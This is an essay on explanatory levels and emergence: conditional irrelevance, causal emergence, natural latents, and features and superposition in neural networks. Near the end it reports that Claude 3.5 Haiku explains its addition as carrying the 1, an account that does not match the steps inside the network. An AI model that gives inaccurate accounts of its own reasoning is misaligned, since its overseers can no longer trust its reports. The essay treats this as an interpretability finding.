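The contrast in a question determines which difference needs explaining, so an answer can leave out a great deal. But how much detail it takes to explain that difference depends on the world, so the contrast doesn't guarantee that the explanation can stop at a high level. If a neuron was exactly at its threshold, the random movement of a few ions might be the reason it fired rather than staying silent. Someone who wants to stop at the cell's voltage has to show that lower-level details make no difference to the contrast in question.

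### Conditional irrelevance

Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, states a condition under which lower-level details make no further difference to an effect. The condition involves an effect E, a higher-level variable X, such as the mean energy of the particles in a gas, and many lower-level variables Y, such as the energy of each particle. Changing either X or the Ys can change E. The Ys are conditionally irrelevant to E if, once an intervention has fixed X, no further change in the Ys that is consistent with that value of X changes E. One can then explain E by X alone without losing information about what E depends on.

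A gas pushing on a piston is a good example. A particle of mass m that hits the piston head-on at speed v and bounces straight back at the same speed transfers momentum 2mv to it. If the opposite wall is a distance L away, the particle returns after a time 2L/v, so its average force on the piston is mv²/L. In a gas, the motion is spread evenly over three directions, so on average only a third of each particle's mv² contributes to the force on the piston. Since a particle's kinetic energy e is ½mv², its average force is 2e/(3L). The total force from N particles is therefore 2/(3L) times the sum of their energies, or 2N/(3L) times their mean energy.

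Now take just four particles and let L be 2 metres. The energies below are absurdly large for particles, to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Energies (joules) | Mean | Average force on piston (newtons) | Any particle above 10 joules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 4 | No |
| 1, 2, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 | No |
| 0, 0, 1, 11 | 3 | 4 | Yes |
| 3, 3, 3, 9 | 4.5 | 6 | No |

The individual energies affect the force only through their mean. Giving one particle 9 joules instead of 3 raises the mean, which increases the force from 4 newtons to 6. But redistributing energy among the particles while the mean stays at 3 leaves the force unchanged. Somebody who knows the mean, the number of particles and the size of the box would learn nothing more about the force from the four separate values.

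Conditional irrelevance is always relative to a particular effect, so the condition can fail if we change the effect. Suppose that the box has a thin patch that only a particle with more than 10 joules can break. The mean is 3 in all three rows, but the patch holds for the energies in the first two and may break for those in the third, so the mean is no longer enough to predict whether the patch will break. Evaporation and many chemical reactions also depend on the fastest molecules. Temperature is enough to explain them in a large gas at equilibrium, because it fixes the proportion of fast molecules, but not in a gas that hasn't reached equilibrium.

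Molecular detail isn't completely irrelevant even for the piston. If all four particles moved parallel to the piston, their mean energy could still be 3 joules, but they would exert no force on it. In a real gas such arrangements are so rare that they can be ignored. Woodward describes the irrelevance of molecular detail in a gas as almost but not quite true, and treats complete irrelevance as an ideal case. *Autonomy generalised* builds on this with an account in which autonomy can be partial, so that only some lower-level details matter.

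Woodward requires every low-level arrangement consistent with a high-level state to have the same effect. This is stronger than the claim, often made by philosophers, that many different low-level arrangements can produce the same high-level state. Sometimes no manageable set of higher-level variables meets Woodward's condition, and then a high-level explanation may be impossible, so convenience alone can't justify stopping at a higher level.

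Povich and Craver apply similar reasoning to neurons. An action potential, the electrical pulse that travels along a neuron, makes the cell release neurotransmitter. The exact arrangement of ions and channels affects this release only through the membrane's voltage, so an explanation of the release can cite the action potential and leave out the arrangement. But Machamer and colleagues were explaining how the voltage changes, and for that the channels are essential. A neurobiologist can reasonably stop at different levels for these two questions.

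Woodward also requires that an explanation show what the effect depends on. In the mid-1950s Richard Feynman said he did not understand superconductivity, although he had helped to create the theory of electrons from which it presumably follows. Knowing that a derivation must exist did not give him an explanation. John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer later explained superconductivity by showing what it depends on. Unlike Strevens, Woodward doesn't require an explanation to start from a physical description of the event.

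### Quarter-neurons and atoms

A serious objection to the mechanistic approach is that it offers no principled way to choose parts or levels. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, considers a neuron that releases neurotransmitter when exposed to neurotransmitter. The textbook explanation describes receptors, channels, ions and membranes. Franklin-Hall instead divides the neuron into four large chunks. Exposure changes the state of one chunk, which changes the next, and so on until the last one releases neurotransmitter. This account is true, describes causes and has organised parts, but nobody would accept it as a good explanation. A model of every atom in the neuron also meets the same basic requirements, but seems far too detailed.

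Craver proposes several tests for real components. Scientists should be able to detect them in independent ways and use them to change other things, and they should exist under normal conditions and have stable properties. Quarter-neurons pass all of these tests. They also pass Craver's more sophisticated test, mutual manipulability, which requires that changing the part can change what the whole does and activating the whole can change what the part does. A stricter stability test doesn't help, because many proteins lose their shape outside a narrow range of acidity, so demanding the most stable parts would lead to the particles of physics.

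One could say instead that good parts are those the field accepts. Franklin-Hall compares this to defining a species as whatever taxonomists recognise as a species. Such a definition describes what scientists do without explaining why it works. This is a fair criticism of Machamer and colleagues, who say there is "no logical story" about how the accepted activities became privileged.

Franklin-Hall raises a further problem about where explanation should stop. Mechanists think that a rule linking a neuron's inputs to its outputs is not an explanation, because it treats the neuron as a black box. They think we explain more by opening the box and describing the parts. But if that is right, we should explain even more by opening each part, and so on down to physics.

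Conditional irrelevance is a good criterion for when to stop opening black boxes. Opening a box helps explain an effect if its contents make a difference to the effect and the existing description leaves that difference out. Once the description includes everything that makes a difference to the effect, opening more boxes doesn't help explain it, though it may help explain something else.

Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, disputes whether Woodward's framework can support high-level explanations at all, arguing that it either fails to prefer them or recommends explanations that are too abstract. Suppose a pigeon pecks at anything red, and someone shows it a scarlet target. "The target was red" explains the peck better than "the target was scarlet", because a crimson target would have worked too. But the same reasoning seems to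 favour lumping red targets together with every other cause of pecking, such as tickling the pigeon. Woodward replies that a good model lists colour and tickling as separate causes, because they can vary independently and a blindfold would block the effect of colour but not of tickling.

That deals well with the worry about excessive abstraction, but Woodward concedes much of the other half of the objection. He holds that the high-level explanation would be no worse than the full physical one if we could produce both, but he doesn't argue that it would be better. So Franklin-Hall is right that conditional irrelevance gives us no reason to prefer the high-level explanation when both are available. However, someone who thinks explanations may stop early needs only the weaker claim that stopping loses nothing relevant.

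The quarter-neurons are harder to exclude. If we know that the second quarter is active, the details of its molecules may make no further difference to whether the neuron releases neurotransmitter, so conditional irrelevance permits this way of dividing the cell too. A better reason to exclude them comes from Woodward's idea that an explanation should let us work out what would have happened if things had been different. The textbook model lets us work out what happens if a drug blocks the sodium channels, and the quarter-neuron model doesn't. Povich and Craver add that mechanisms tend to divide most naturally at the interfaces between nearly independent components, and the middle of a nerve fibre is not such an interface.

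These criteria come in degrees and could favour different divisions, so they narrow the choice of parts but don't always settle it. This would be a serious defect in a theory that promised one correct set of parts, but it is less of a problem for people who think the right parts depend on what one wants to explain.

### Is more detail better?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Craver denies that adding detail always improves an explanation, though some critics have read him that way. An "ideally complete" explanation would often be unwieldy, and scientists have legitimate practical reasons for leaving details out. Craver and David Kaplan have since defended the more precise claim that more *relevant* details are better, where relevance depends on the contrast to be explained.

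Levy and Bechtel see omission more positively in *Abstraction and the organization of mechanisms*. They argue that when a behaviour depends on how a mechanism's parts are connected, researchers can explain it by ignoring the parts' details and using tools such as graph theory to work out how anything connected that way would behave. For example, if the product of a process slows its own production, the amount will tend to settle at a steady level, whether the product is a protein in a cell or heat in a house with a thermostat. The protein's chemistry would not help explain what the two cases have in common.

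Whether a field's stopping point is a compromise depends on why scientists leave out details. If they do so only for practical reasons, it is a compromise, and the complete account is still the ideal. If the details are irrelevant, someone with unlimited time and computing power could stop in the same place and lose nothing.

Craver and Kaplan's claim seems to support the second reading, but it has a problem. The sodium channel is relevant to the neuron's firing, and the channel's atoms are relevant to how the channel works. If the parts of a relevant part are always relevant too, then asking for all the relevant details leads back to the atoms, and perhaps further.

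William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen say that scientists produce a "cascade" of explanations, in which each lower level accounts for a different phenomenon and does not replace the explanation above it. In their view, the channel's atoms help explain why the channel opens when it does, which we take as given when explaining the neuron's firing. It is reasonable to stop at the channel as long as the atoms affect the firing only through when and how the channel opens. Explaining why one patient's neurons misfire and another's don't may still require going down to a single altered amino acid.

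## The case for objective levels without a privileged bottom

Even if the right level at which to stop an explanation depends on the question, researchers can't choose which levels will work. Nobody decided, for example, that a gas's mean energy would be enough to predict its force on a piston. Some scientists and philosophers conclude that a system has several real levels, which people have to discover, and that a level isn't special just because it is the lowest.

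### Nearly separate parts

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist Herbert Simon argued that complex systems very often consist of subsystems that have subsystems of their own. Many are also "nearly decomposable", meaning the interactions between subsystems are weak compared with those inside them, though not negligible.

Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Good insulation separates its rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Suppose every cubicle starts at a different temperature. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room have nearly evened out, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the rooms have evened out too. We can ignore the other rooms when predicting the next hour in one room. Predicting the next few days requires the average temperature of each room, but not the temperatures of its cubicles. The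 insulation makes rooms a useful level here, regardless of who is making the predictions.

Simon also gave a reason why such systems are common. Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, build watches of about 1,000 parts, and an unfinished assembly falls apart whenever the phone rings. Tempus builds each watch in one go, while Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts and then combines them. If each part carries a 1% chance of interruption, Tempus completes about 44 watches per million attempts and takes roughly 4,000 times as long per watch as Hora. Likewise, evolution should reach complex forms much faster through stable intermediate ones. This is a good argument about things that grow by assembly, but it gives little reason to expect separate parts in a neural network, whose weights all change together during training.

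Simon called it "somewhat arbitrary" where we stop dividing such a hierarchy, and so which units we treat as the smallest. Some astronomers, for example, can treat whole galaxies as elementary. To find the subsystems, we have to look at what interacts with what, because nerve cells and telephone wires allow strong interactions between things that aren't close together.

### Patterns and scales

In *More Is Different* (1972), the physicist Philip Anderson accepted that everything obeys the laws of particle physics but denied that we could reconstruct the rest of science from them. One of his examples is molecular symmetry. The laws that govern a molecule hardly distinguish left from right, and a small molecule such as ammonia flips so quickly between its two mirror-image forms that it favours neither. A sugar molecule made by a living thing is too large to flip in any reasonable time, so it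 stays in one form. Anderson concluded that each level of complexity requires new concepts. His argument is partly about what people can work out. Simon similarly said that one can be a reductionist in principle and a holist in practice. This still leaves open which higher-level concepts describe something real.

In *Real Patterns* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that a pattern is real if using it makes the record of the data shorter than a full list, whether or not anyone has noticed the pattern. For example, a picture might be made of alternating bars, each ten dots wide, with some dots changed at random. We could record it by listing every dot, or by writing "bars of ten" and listing the exceptions. The second record is shorter unless so many dots have been changed that the list of exceptions cancels the saving.

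The same holds for patterns that move. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off by a simple rule, and a pattern of five cells called a glider travels diagonally across the grid. Unless the glider hits something, someone who knows about gliders can predict where it will be in 400 steps without computing any individual cell. Being easy to define is not enough. Dennett's example is the centre of the smallest sphere containing every sock he had ever lost, which is as well defined as a centre of gravity but useless for prediction.

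Dennett allowed that two people could find different patterns in the same data, each accepting different errors, and that nothing would settle who is right. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) objects that this leaves it unclear how realist the account is. It proposes a stricter test, which requires that a short program can compute the interpretation linking the physical system to the pattern. This is a sensible addition, because with a sufficiently complicated interpretation, one can find almost any pattern in almost anything.

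In *Every Thing Must Go* (2007), James Ladyman and Don Ross extended Dennett's idea to everything that exists. The philosopher McAllister places their view within structural realism, which holds that structures are real and individual entities are not. For Ladyman and Ross, what exists is relative to scale. There are no cats at the scale of quantum physics, but cats are no less real at the scale where biologists study them. They still give physics a kind of priority, since they would reject a biological hypothesis that conflicted with well-established fundamental physics. In their view, physics therefore limits which hypotheses other sciences can accept, but its objects are no more real than the ones those sciences study.

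### Why microscopic detail drops out

Physics provides some of the best evidence that detail can be irrelevant. If we heat water in a sealed container at the right pressure, the liquid and the vapour become more alike, until at about 374°C their densities are equal. Just below this critical temperature T_c, the difference in density is roughly proportional to (T_c − T)^0.33. Carbon dioxide reaches its critical point at about 31°C, but the exponent is the same. Physicists call this universality, and it extends to the magnetisation of certain magnets, which have almost nothing in common with a fluid.

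Robert Batterman argues in *The Devil in the Details* (2002) that a derivation from the molecules of water alone would not explain why such different materials share an exponent. The explanation comes from the renormalisation group, a method in which physicists replace each small block of particles with a single averaged unit, rescale the result, and repeat. Most of the differences between materials shrink with each round, so their descriptions converge. The differences that remain are mainly in the number of spatial dimensions and the symmetry of the system.

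This argument starts from a microscopic description, as a reductionist can point out, but it shows that a wide range of such descriptions would have led to the same exponent, so no particular one is needed to explain it. The critical temperature, by contrast, depends on the molecules.

### When a grouping is self-contained

Researchers have since tried to turn these ideas into tests for any system. The tests are easiest to compare on a small example, such as a system with four states. From state 1, 2 or 3, the system goes to state 1, 2 or 3 with probability 1/3 each. From state 4, it stays where it is. This system is a Markov chain, meaning that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state.

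A coarse-graining is a rule that groups many low-level states into one higher-level state. We could group states 1, 2 and 3 as A and call state 4 B. The grouped system is itself a Markov chain, however it starts, if any two states in the same group have the same total probability of moving to each group. Mathematicians call this strong lumpability. States 1, 2 and 3 each lead to A with probability 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 1 and to B with probability 0, so this grouping meets the condition. Grouping 1 with 2 and 3 with 4 does not. State 3 leads to the first group with probability 2/3 and state 4 never does, so the probability of moving to the first group depends on which state in the second group the system is in.

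Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, develop this idea by comparing higher levels to software. When a computer runs the command c = a + b, the value of c depends on the values of a and b and not on the individual electrons in the transistors. They define three ways in which a level can be self-contained:

- A level is *informationally closed* if knowing the microscopic past would not improve predictions of the level's future beyond what its own past allows.
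- It is *causally closed* if its own past reveals every microscopic distinction that makes a difference to its future. Rosas and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to informational closure.
- The definition of *computational closure* uses the simplest machine that reproduces a process's behaviour. We build this machine by treating two past histories as the same state whenever they give the same predictions. A level is computationally closed if its machine is a coarse-graining of the machine for the microscopic process.

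If we form a level by grouping present states, informational closure implies computational closure, but not the reverse. Suppose that states 1 and 3 of a different system each lead to 1 or 2 with equal probability, while states 2 and 4 each lead to 3 or 4 with equal probability. If we group 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, and start in a random state, the sequence of groups looks like a series of fair coin tosses, and the machine for that has a single state. A one-state machine is a coarse-graining of any machine, so the level is computationally closed. But someone who knows the microscopic state can predict the next group every time. Informational closure is therefore the better test of whether we can ignore the lower level.

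Several levels can be informationally closed at once. There are 15 ways to group the four states in the main example, and six of them are closed: keeping all four separate, joining any two of the first three, joining all three, and putting everything together. Rosas and colleagues handle this by comparing the levels' machines. States 1, 2 and 3 give identical predictions, so the full four-state system has a machine with only two states, as does every other closed grouping that keeps state 4 separate. The six levels therefore amount to two different computations, one of which is trivial.

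Other systems have several distinct levels. Rosas and colleagues describe a walker moving at random around a network with two communities of 10 nodes and three of 20. Links are much stronger within communities than between them. The community the walker is in forms a closed level, and so does the size of that community. Together with the individual nodes, that makes three nested levels.

Closure alone does not make a level interesting. In one example, cells on a ring are on or off, and each cell is on at the next step if an odd number of cells among itself and its two neighbours are on now. Every cell contributes to exactly three of the new values, so whether the total number of "on" cells is odd or even never changes. This parity is a perfectly closed level, but we can learn almost nothing from it about what the cells are doing.

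### Effective information

Erik Hoel has tried to measure how much difference the states at each level make to what happens next. Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, imagines setting a system to each of its n states equally often and recording the next state. The effective information is

EI = (1/n) Σᵢ D(pᵢ ‖ p̄),

where pᵢ gives the probabilities of the next state after setting state i, and p̄ is the average of all the pᵢ. D measures how different two distributions are. For each possible next state, we multiply its probability under pᵢ by log₂ of the ratio of its probabilities under pᵢ and p̄, and then add up the results.

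In the four-state system, each state has an average probability of 1/4 of coming next. The calculation is then:

- For states 1, 2 and 3: 3 × (1/3) × log₂((1/3)/(1/4)) = log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.415 bits each.
- For state 4: 1 × log₂(1/(1/4)) = 2 bits.
- Average: (3 × 0.415 + 2)/4 ≈ 0.81 bits.

With the two groups, we set A half the time and B half the time, and each always leads to itself. Each contributes log₂(1/(1/2)) = 1 bit, so the average is 1 bit. Hoel calls this increase "causal emergence" and compares it to an error-correcting code. Sending a message by choosing among all four states would produce many errors, because the system scrambles the first three, while choosing between A and B uses fewer symbols but produces no errors.

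Effective information picks out one of the six closed groupings:

| Closed grouping | Share of interventions on the group with state 4 | Effective information |
|---|---|---|
| {1}, {2}, {3}, {4} | 1/4 | 0.81 bits |
| {1, 2}, {3}, {4}, or another pair | 1/3 | 0.92 bits |
| {1, 2, 3}, {4} | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| {1, 2, 3, 4} | 1 | 0 bits |

The middle column also shows why grouping increases effective information. After one step, we can tell only whether an intervention set state 4 or one of the other states. If a fraction q of interventions set state 4, the effective information is −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q), which is greatest when q is 1/2. Grouping the first three states raises q from 1/4 to 1/2, because the method gives each group an equal share of the interventions.

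The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, makes this objection with a similar example and calls the whole effect a normalisation issue. If we set the four states equally often and only then group them, A gets 3/4 of the interventions and B gets 1/4, which gives 0.81 bits at both levels. We could also get 1 bit without grouping, by setting state 4 half the time and each of the others a sixth of the time. Aaronson adds that the microscopic state must predict at least as well as the group, since we can work out the group from it.

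Hoel replies that equal shares make sense at each level. To test a light switch, we try "on" and "off" equally often, without counting the arrangements of atoms that correspond to each. This is a fair description of how people do experiments, but Aaronson seems right that it doesn't show that the higher level contains more causal information than the lower one.

Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, acknowledges that the first theory depended on this assumption and recognised only one scale. In the new version, each scale's contribution is what it adds to the certainty of causes and effects. When interventions are weighted equally, one form of the measure is effective information divided by log₂ of the number of states. In the example, this gives 0.41 with four states, 0.58 with three groups and 1 with two. The lowest level therefore contributes 0.41, the next adds 0.17 and the last adds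 0.42, so the two-group level no longer replaces the others.

Hoel says that the gains no longer depend on using equal shares at every level, and this is true in the example. If we carry equal microscopic interventions up to the groups, the measure still rises from 0.41 to 0.81. However, the information is 0.81 bits at both levels, so the measure rises only because the divisor falls from 2 to 1. A larger share of the distinctions drawn at the higher level matter, which is a good reason to use that level. But this does not show that A and B have causal power beyond that of the four states, so the measure is a weak answer to Kim's exclusion argument.

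Another problem is that the original theory chose whichever grouping had the most effective information, without requiring it to be closed. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) notes that later researchers added a condition on how well the higher-level states predict the microscopic ones. Hoel's new version discards any grouping that misrepresents the microscopic dynamics. But Hoel argues that closure tests only whether a description is valid, not whether it contributes anything. A closure test therefore works best alongside a test of what the description contributes.

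### Natural latents

A different approach asks when two observers with different concepts must have some concept in common. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two observers who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables, or "latents". A latent is natural if it meets two conditions:

- *Mediation*: once we know the latent, X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂.
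- *Redundancy*: we can work out the latent from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

Temperature is approximately natural for two well-separated regions of a gas at equilibrium. We can estimate it from either region, and once we know it, observing the molecules in one region gives us almost no further information about those in the other.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that if one observer's latent is natural, any latent that a second observer uses to explain the connection between X₁ and X₂ must determine it. This is because everything the two parts share has to pass through the second observer's latent, and the natural latent is something they share. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. The second observer could use either X₁ or X₂ itself as a latent, so a latent that every alternative determines must be readable from each part.

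In the four-state system, let X₁ be the present state and X₂ the next one. The label "A or B" is an exact natural latent. It satisfies redundancy, meaning that we can read it from either state, because the system never moves between the groups. Once we know that the label is A, the next state is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3, whatever the present state is. None of the other five closed groupings is an exact natural latent. Grouping only 1 and 2, for example, fails redundancy because we can't tell from the next state whether the present one is 3. The result doesn't depend on how often we set the system to each state, as long as both A and B are possible, so Aaronson's objection doesn't apply.

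However, the observers must agree on X₁ and X₂. Two neighbouring regions of a gas share more than a temperature, and some pairs of variables have no natural latent. The inquirer still chooses which variables to relate, even if the system then determines the answer.

### Levels that almost pass

Most real systems pass these tests only approximately, if they pass at all. Rosas and colleagues point out that grouping the states of a Markov chain usually doesn't produce another Markov chain. To see what approximation involves, suppose that state 3 in the example now moves to state 4 one time in a hundred and otherwise behaves as before. Then A is no longer closed, because the chance of leaving it is 1% from state 3 and zero from states 1 and 2.

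For the next few steps, we can ignore this and treat A as permanent. Over 1,000 steps that would be a serious mistake, because the chance of still being in A is only about 4%. A two-state model in which the system leaves A with probability 1/300 at each step predicts this chance almost exactly, because the system spends about a third of its time in state 3 while in A. This illustrates Simon's point about the rooms, that in the long run what happens inside a part matters only in aggregate.

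Wentworth and Lorell's theorems also allow for small errors. In one of their examples, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and records whether heads or tails was more common in each batch. The two batches nearly always agree, so the majority is almost redundant. The theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

How much error is acceptable depends on the researcher's purpose, so the view is somewhat less independent of the researcher than it first appears. But once a researcher chooses to tolerate a 1% error, which groupings stay within that limit is a fact about the system.

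### Applications to neural networks

Rosas and colleagues apply their test to a Hopfield network, a simple model of memory. Its n neurons each have the value +1 or −1, and it stores several patterns pᵘ, where pᵢᵘ is the value of neuron i in pattern u. The weight between neurons i and j is wᵢⱼ = (1/n) Σᵤ pᵢᵘ pⱼᵘ. Let Zᵘ = (1/n) Σᵢ pᵢᵘ xᵢ measure how closely the present values xᵢ match pattern u. The total input to neuron j is then

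Σᵢ wᵢⱼ xᵢ = Σᵤ pⱼᵘ Zᵘ.

The match scores therefore determine the probabilities of everything the neurons do next, including the next match scores. They form an informationally closed level, usually with far fewer variables than there are neurons, so the network clearly has a real level above its neurons. But a formula sets the weights of a Hopfield network, so nobody had to discover what it stores.

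There is much less evidence about trained networks. Hoel reports that effective information changes as networks learn, and mentions interpretability as a possible use of the new theory, but does not test the theory on a trained network. A language model's internal calculations are deterministic, but that would not rule out a gain from grouping. In one of Hoel's examples, grouping takes a deterministic network of six logic gates from 2.43 to 3 bits, because many of its low-level states lead to the same next state.

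The main obstacle is size. Four states can be grouped in 15 ways and ten states in 115,975, while a single layer of Llama 3.1 8B passes on 4,096 numbers, each with many possible values. Rosas and colleagues acknowledge that the machines their theory needs are difficult to estimate for large systems, and Hoel's search has the same problem with size. Interpretability researchers therefore usually start with a proposed high-level model and check whether interventions on it match interventions on the network, a relation called causal abstraction. This can show that a proposed level fits, but it doesn't search for levels nobody has proposed.

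## The case that features are the base units of neural networks

Since 2020, the most influential proposal about the base units of a neural network has been that they are features.

### From cells to directions

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Zoom In* that features are "the fundamental unit of neural networks". They had been studying InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, and called this claim and two others speculative. The others were that weights connect features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. They modelled the list on Theodor Schwann's 1839 cell theory, whose third claim, about how cells form, turned out to be badly wrong.

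Biologists treat the cell as the unit of living things but also study the proteins inside it, so the cell is not a base in the absolute sense. Olah and colleagues introduced their claims with a history of scientists "zooming in" to cells, then DNA, then subatomic particles. They added that their claims were partly about which ways of understanding networks are useful. In its original form, then, the claim that features are the base units may require only that features be relatively fundamental.

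Their best evidence came from curve detectors, neurons that respond to curved edges at a particular angle. The images that the researchers generated to excite one of these neurons as much as possible contained curves. As they rotated a photograph of a curve, one detector gradually stopped responding and the detector for the next angle started. They also set weights by hand, following their account of how the detector works, and the resulting detector behaved much like the original. This last test is the most convincing because it checks the proposed mechanism as well as the correlation with curves.

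Many other neurons responded to several different things. One responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. They make circuits hard to understand, because if a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five, the connection between them could link any of 25 pairs of meanings. Olah and colleagues also found a neuron that detected cars by looking for windows above wheels. In the next layer, the network spread the information about cars over several neurons that mainly detected dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons. Later layers can still tell cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear together.

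If that is right, a feature corresponds to a direction, meaning a particular combination of neurons in a layer, and often not to any single neuron. A single neuron is one such direction, and "the first two neurons in equal amounts" is another.

### Three features in a plane

A layer with two neurons has room for only two perpendicular directions, but it can store three features if their directions overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through a case with three directions 120° apart. Suppose the features are "car", "dog" and "boat", with directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The layer's activations are the sum of the directions for whatever is in the picture. To read a feature back, a later layer takes the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction (it multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results), then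 replaces a negative result with zero.

| In the picture | Activations | Dot products for car, dog, boat | After removing negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Car and dog | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Car, dog and boat | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature present, the layer recovers it exactly. With two, it recovers the right two, but at half strength. With all three, the directions cancel and the activations are the same as for an empty picture, so no method could distinguish the two pictures from the activations alone.

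Superposition therefore works best for rare features. If each of the three appears independently in 1% of pictures, only about 1% of the pictures with at least one of them have more than one. If each appears in half of all pictures, the figure is 57%. Larger layers also have room for far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions in a space grows exponentially with its number of dimensions, n, even though only n directions can be exactly perpendicular to each other.

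Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training can lead a network to store more features than it has dimensions. They trained small networks to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions and recover them. When all the features were always present, the networks stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, they stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, they stored all five, as the corners of a pentagon. Networks without the step that sets negative numbers to zero never stored more than two.

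But the researchers had put the five features into the data themselves, so there was a right answer about what the features were. Nobody has such a list for a language model, and Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear what would carry over to real networks. Polysemantic neurons don't settle the matter either. Shi and colleagues imagine two features with a neuron each, and then turn both directions by 45°. Each neuron now responds to both features, although the directions are still perpendicular and nothing overlaps. (Studies of neurons have since challenged the superposition hypothesis more directly.)

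Elhage and colleagues also suggested that a network in superposition is a noisy simulation of a much larger one, in which every feature has its own neuron. This is an attractive account of the base units, since the features would be the larger network's neurons. However, the features then depend on how large the imagined network is. A very large one might have separate neurons for taxis and vans where a smaller one has a single neuron for cars.

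### How a sparse autoencoder looks for features

If a network stores features in superposition, researchers have to work out the directions from its activations. They usually do this with dictionary learning, a technique for describing signals as sums of a few items from a long list. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write its two halves as

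f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc) and x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

The encoder turns the activations x into a list f of strengths, one for each latent. The function σ sets most of them to zero. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction by its strength and adds the results to get x̂, an approximation of x. (The b terms are constants that training also sets.) Training then tries to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f).

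The first term is the reconstruction error, and S penalises solutions that use many latents. Researchers choose the number of latents and λ, which sets the balance between the two terms.

Each part of this design involves an assumption about features. The decoder can only add up fixed directions, so the design assumes that a feature varies only in strength. Llama's number circles don't fit this assumption well, because a position on a circle takes two coordinates. The design also assumes that the encoder can detect a feature with a weighted sum and a cutoff. The readout in the table above is an encoder of this kind, and it gets the strengths wrong when two features appear together. The reconstruction term weights parts of the activations by size, so a small part counts for little even if later layers rely on it heavily.

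The sparsity term is based on the assumption that few features are present at once. Many different dictionaries of directions could reconstruct the same activations, so this term largely determines which one the autoencoder learns. But it can also favour a worse dictionary. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder might learn six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape. A larger one might learn nine, one for each combination, because a blue square then activates only one latent instead of two.

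Suppose S is the sum of the strengths, and let "blue" and "square" be perpendicular directions of length 1, each present at strength 1. The small autoencoder's penalty is then 1 + 1 = 2. A single latent pointing midway between the two directions reconstructs the same activations with a strength of √2, so the penalty is only about 1.41. Training therefore favours the combined latent, even though the network in the example represents colour and shape separately.

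### What would make features a base

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (not divisible into smaller units). The chemical elements are a good comparison because chemists share one list of them, every ordinary substance consists of them, and no chemical reaction splits one. Olah and colleagues imagined a similar "periodic table of visual features". If features were not unique, the choice of units would partly reflect the researcher or the method. If the list were incomplete, some of the computation would involve unlisted units. If features were divisible, the smaller units would be better candidates for the base units. Leask and colleagues set out these conditions to argue that latents do not meet them, based on comparisons of autoencoders of different sizes.

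Even canonical features would be absolutely fundamental in only one respect. They would be the smallest units of the algorithm, whatever a researcher wanted to know, but they would still depend on the weights that produce them, much as a gold atom has parts, though not chemical ones. This is still a much stronger claim than Olah and colleagues needed.

It also matters what "feature" refers to. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, complain that researchers use it both for something inside the network, such as a direction, and for a property of the input, such as being a curve. Philosophers call the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) use both meanings in *Unboxing the Black Box*. They call the feature the fundamental unit of a network's representations, describe it as a property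 encoded in neurons, and then define it formally as a direction.

The conditions for canonical units can give different results for vehicles and contents. "Blue square" is a divisible content, since it combines a colour with a shape. But a network might represent it with a single direction that later layers respond to as a whole. Conversely, two networks could both represent curves with vehicles that have nothing in common. Since vehicles have the causal effects in a network, a claim about the base units of its computation has to be about vehicles.

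### Would success be a miracle?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the most developed philosophical defence of features. They argue that a network must have learned regularities in its training data if it does well on new inputs, so its internal steps contain an explanation of its answers. They call the idealised form of this explanation the network's "ur-explanation", and say that researchers should try to extract it.

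This gives them a way to judge researchers' explanations. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1 leads to the right output but does not match the steps inside the network.

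Ayonrinde and Jaburi also use three conditions, from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, for activations to represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information, and copying in activations from another input must be able to make the network misrepresent the property. Llama's arithmetic seems to meet the third condition, since activations copied from "6+8=" made the model answer February to an unrelated question about months. These conditions exclude directions that merely correlate with a property.

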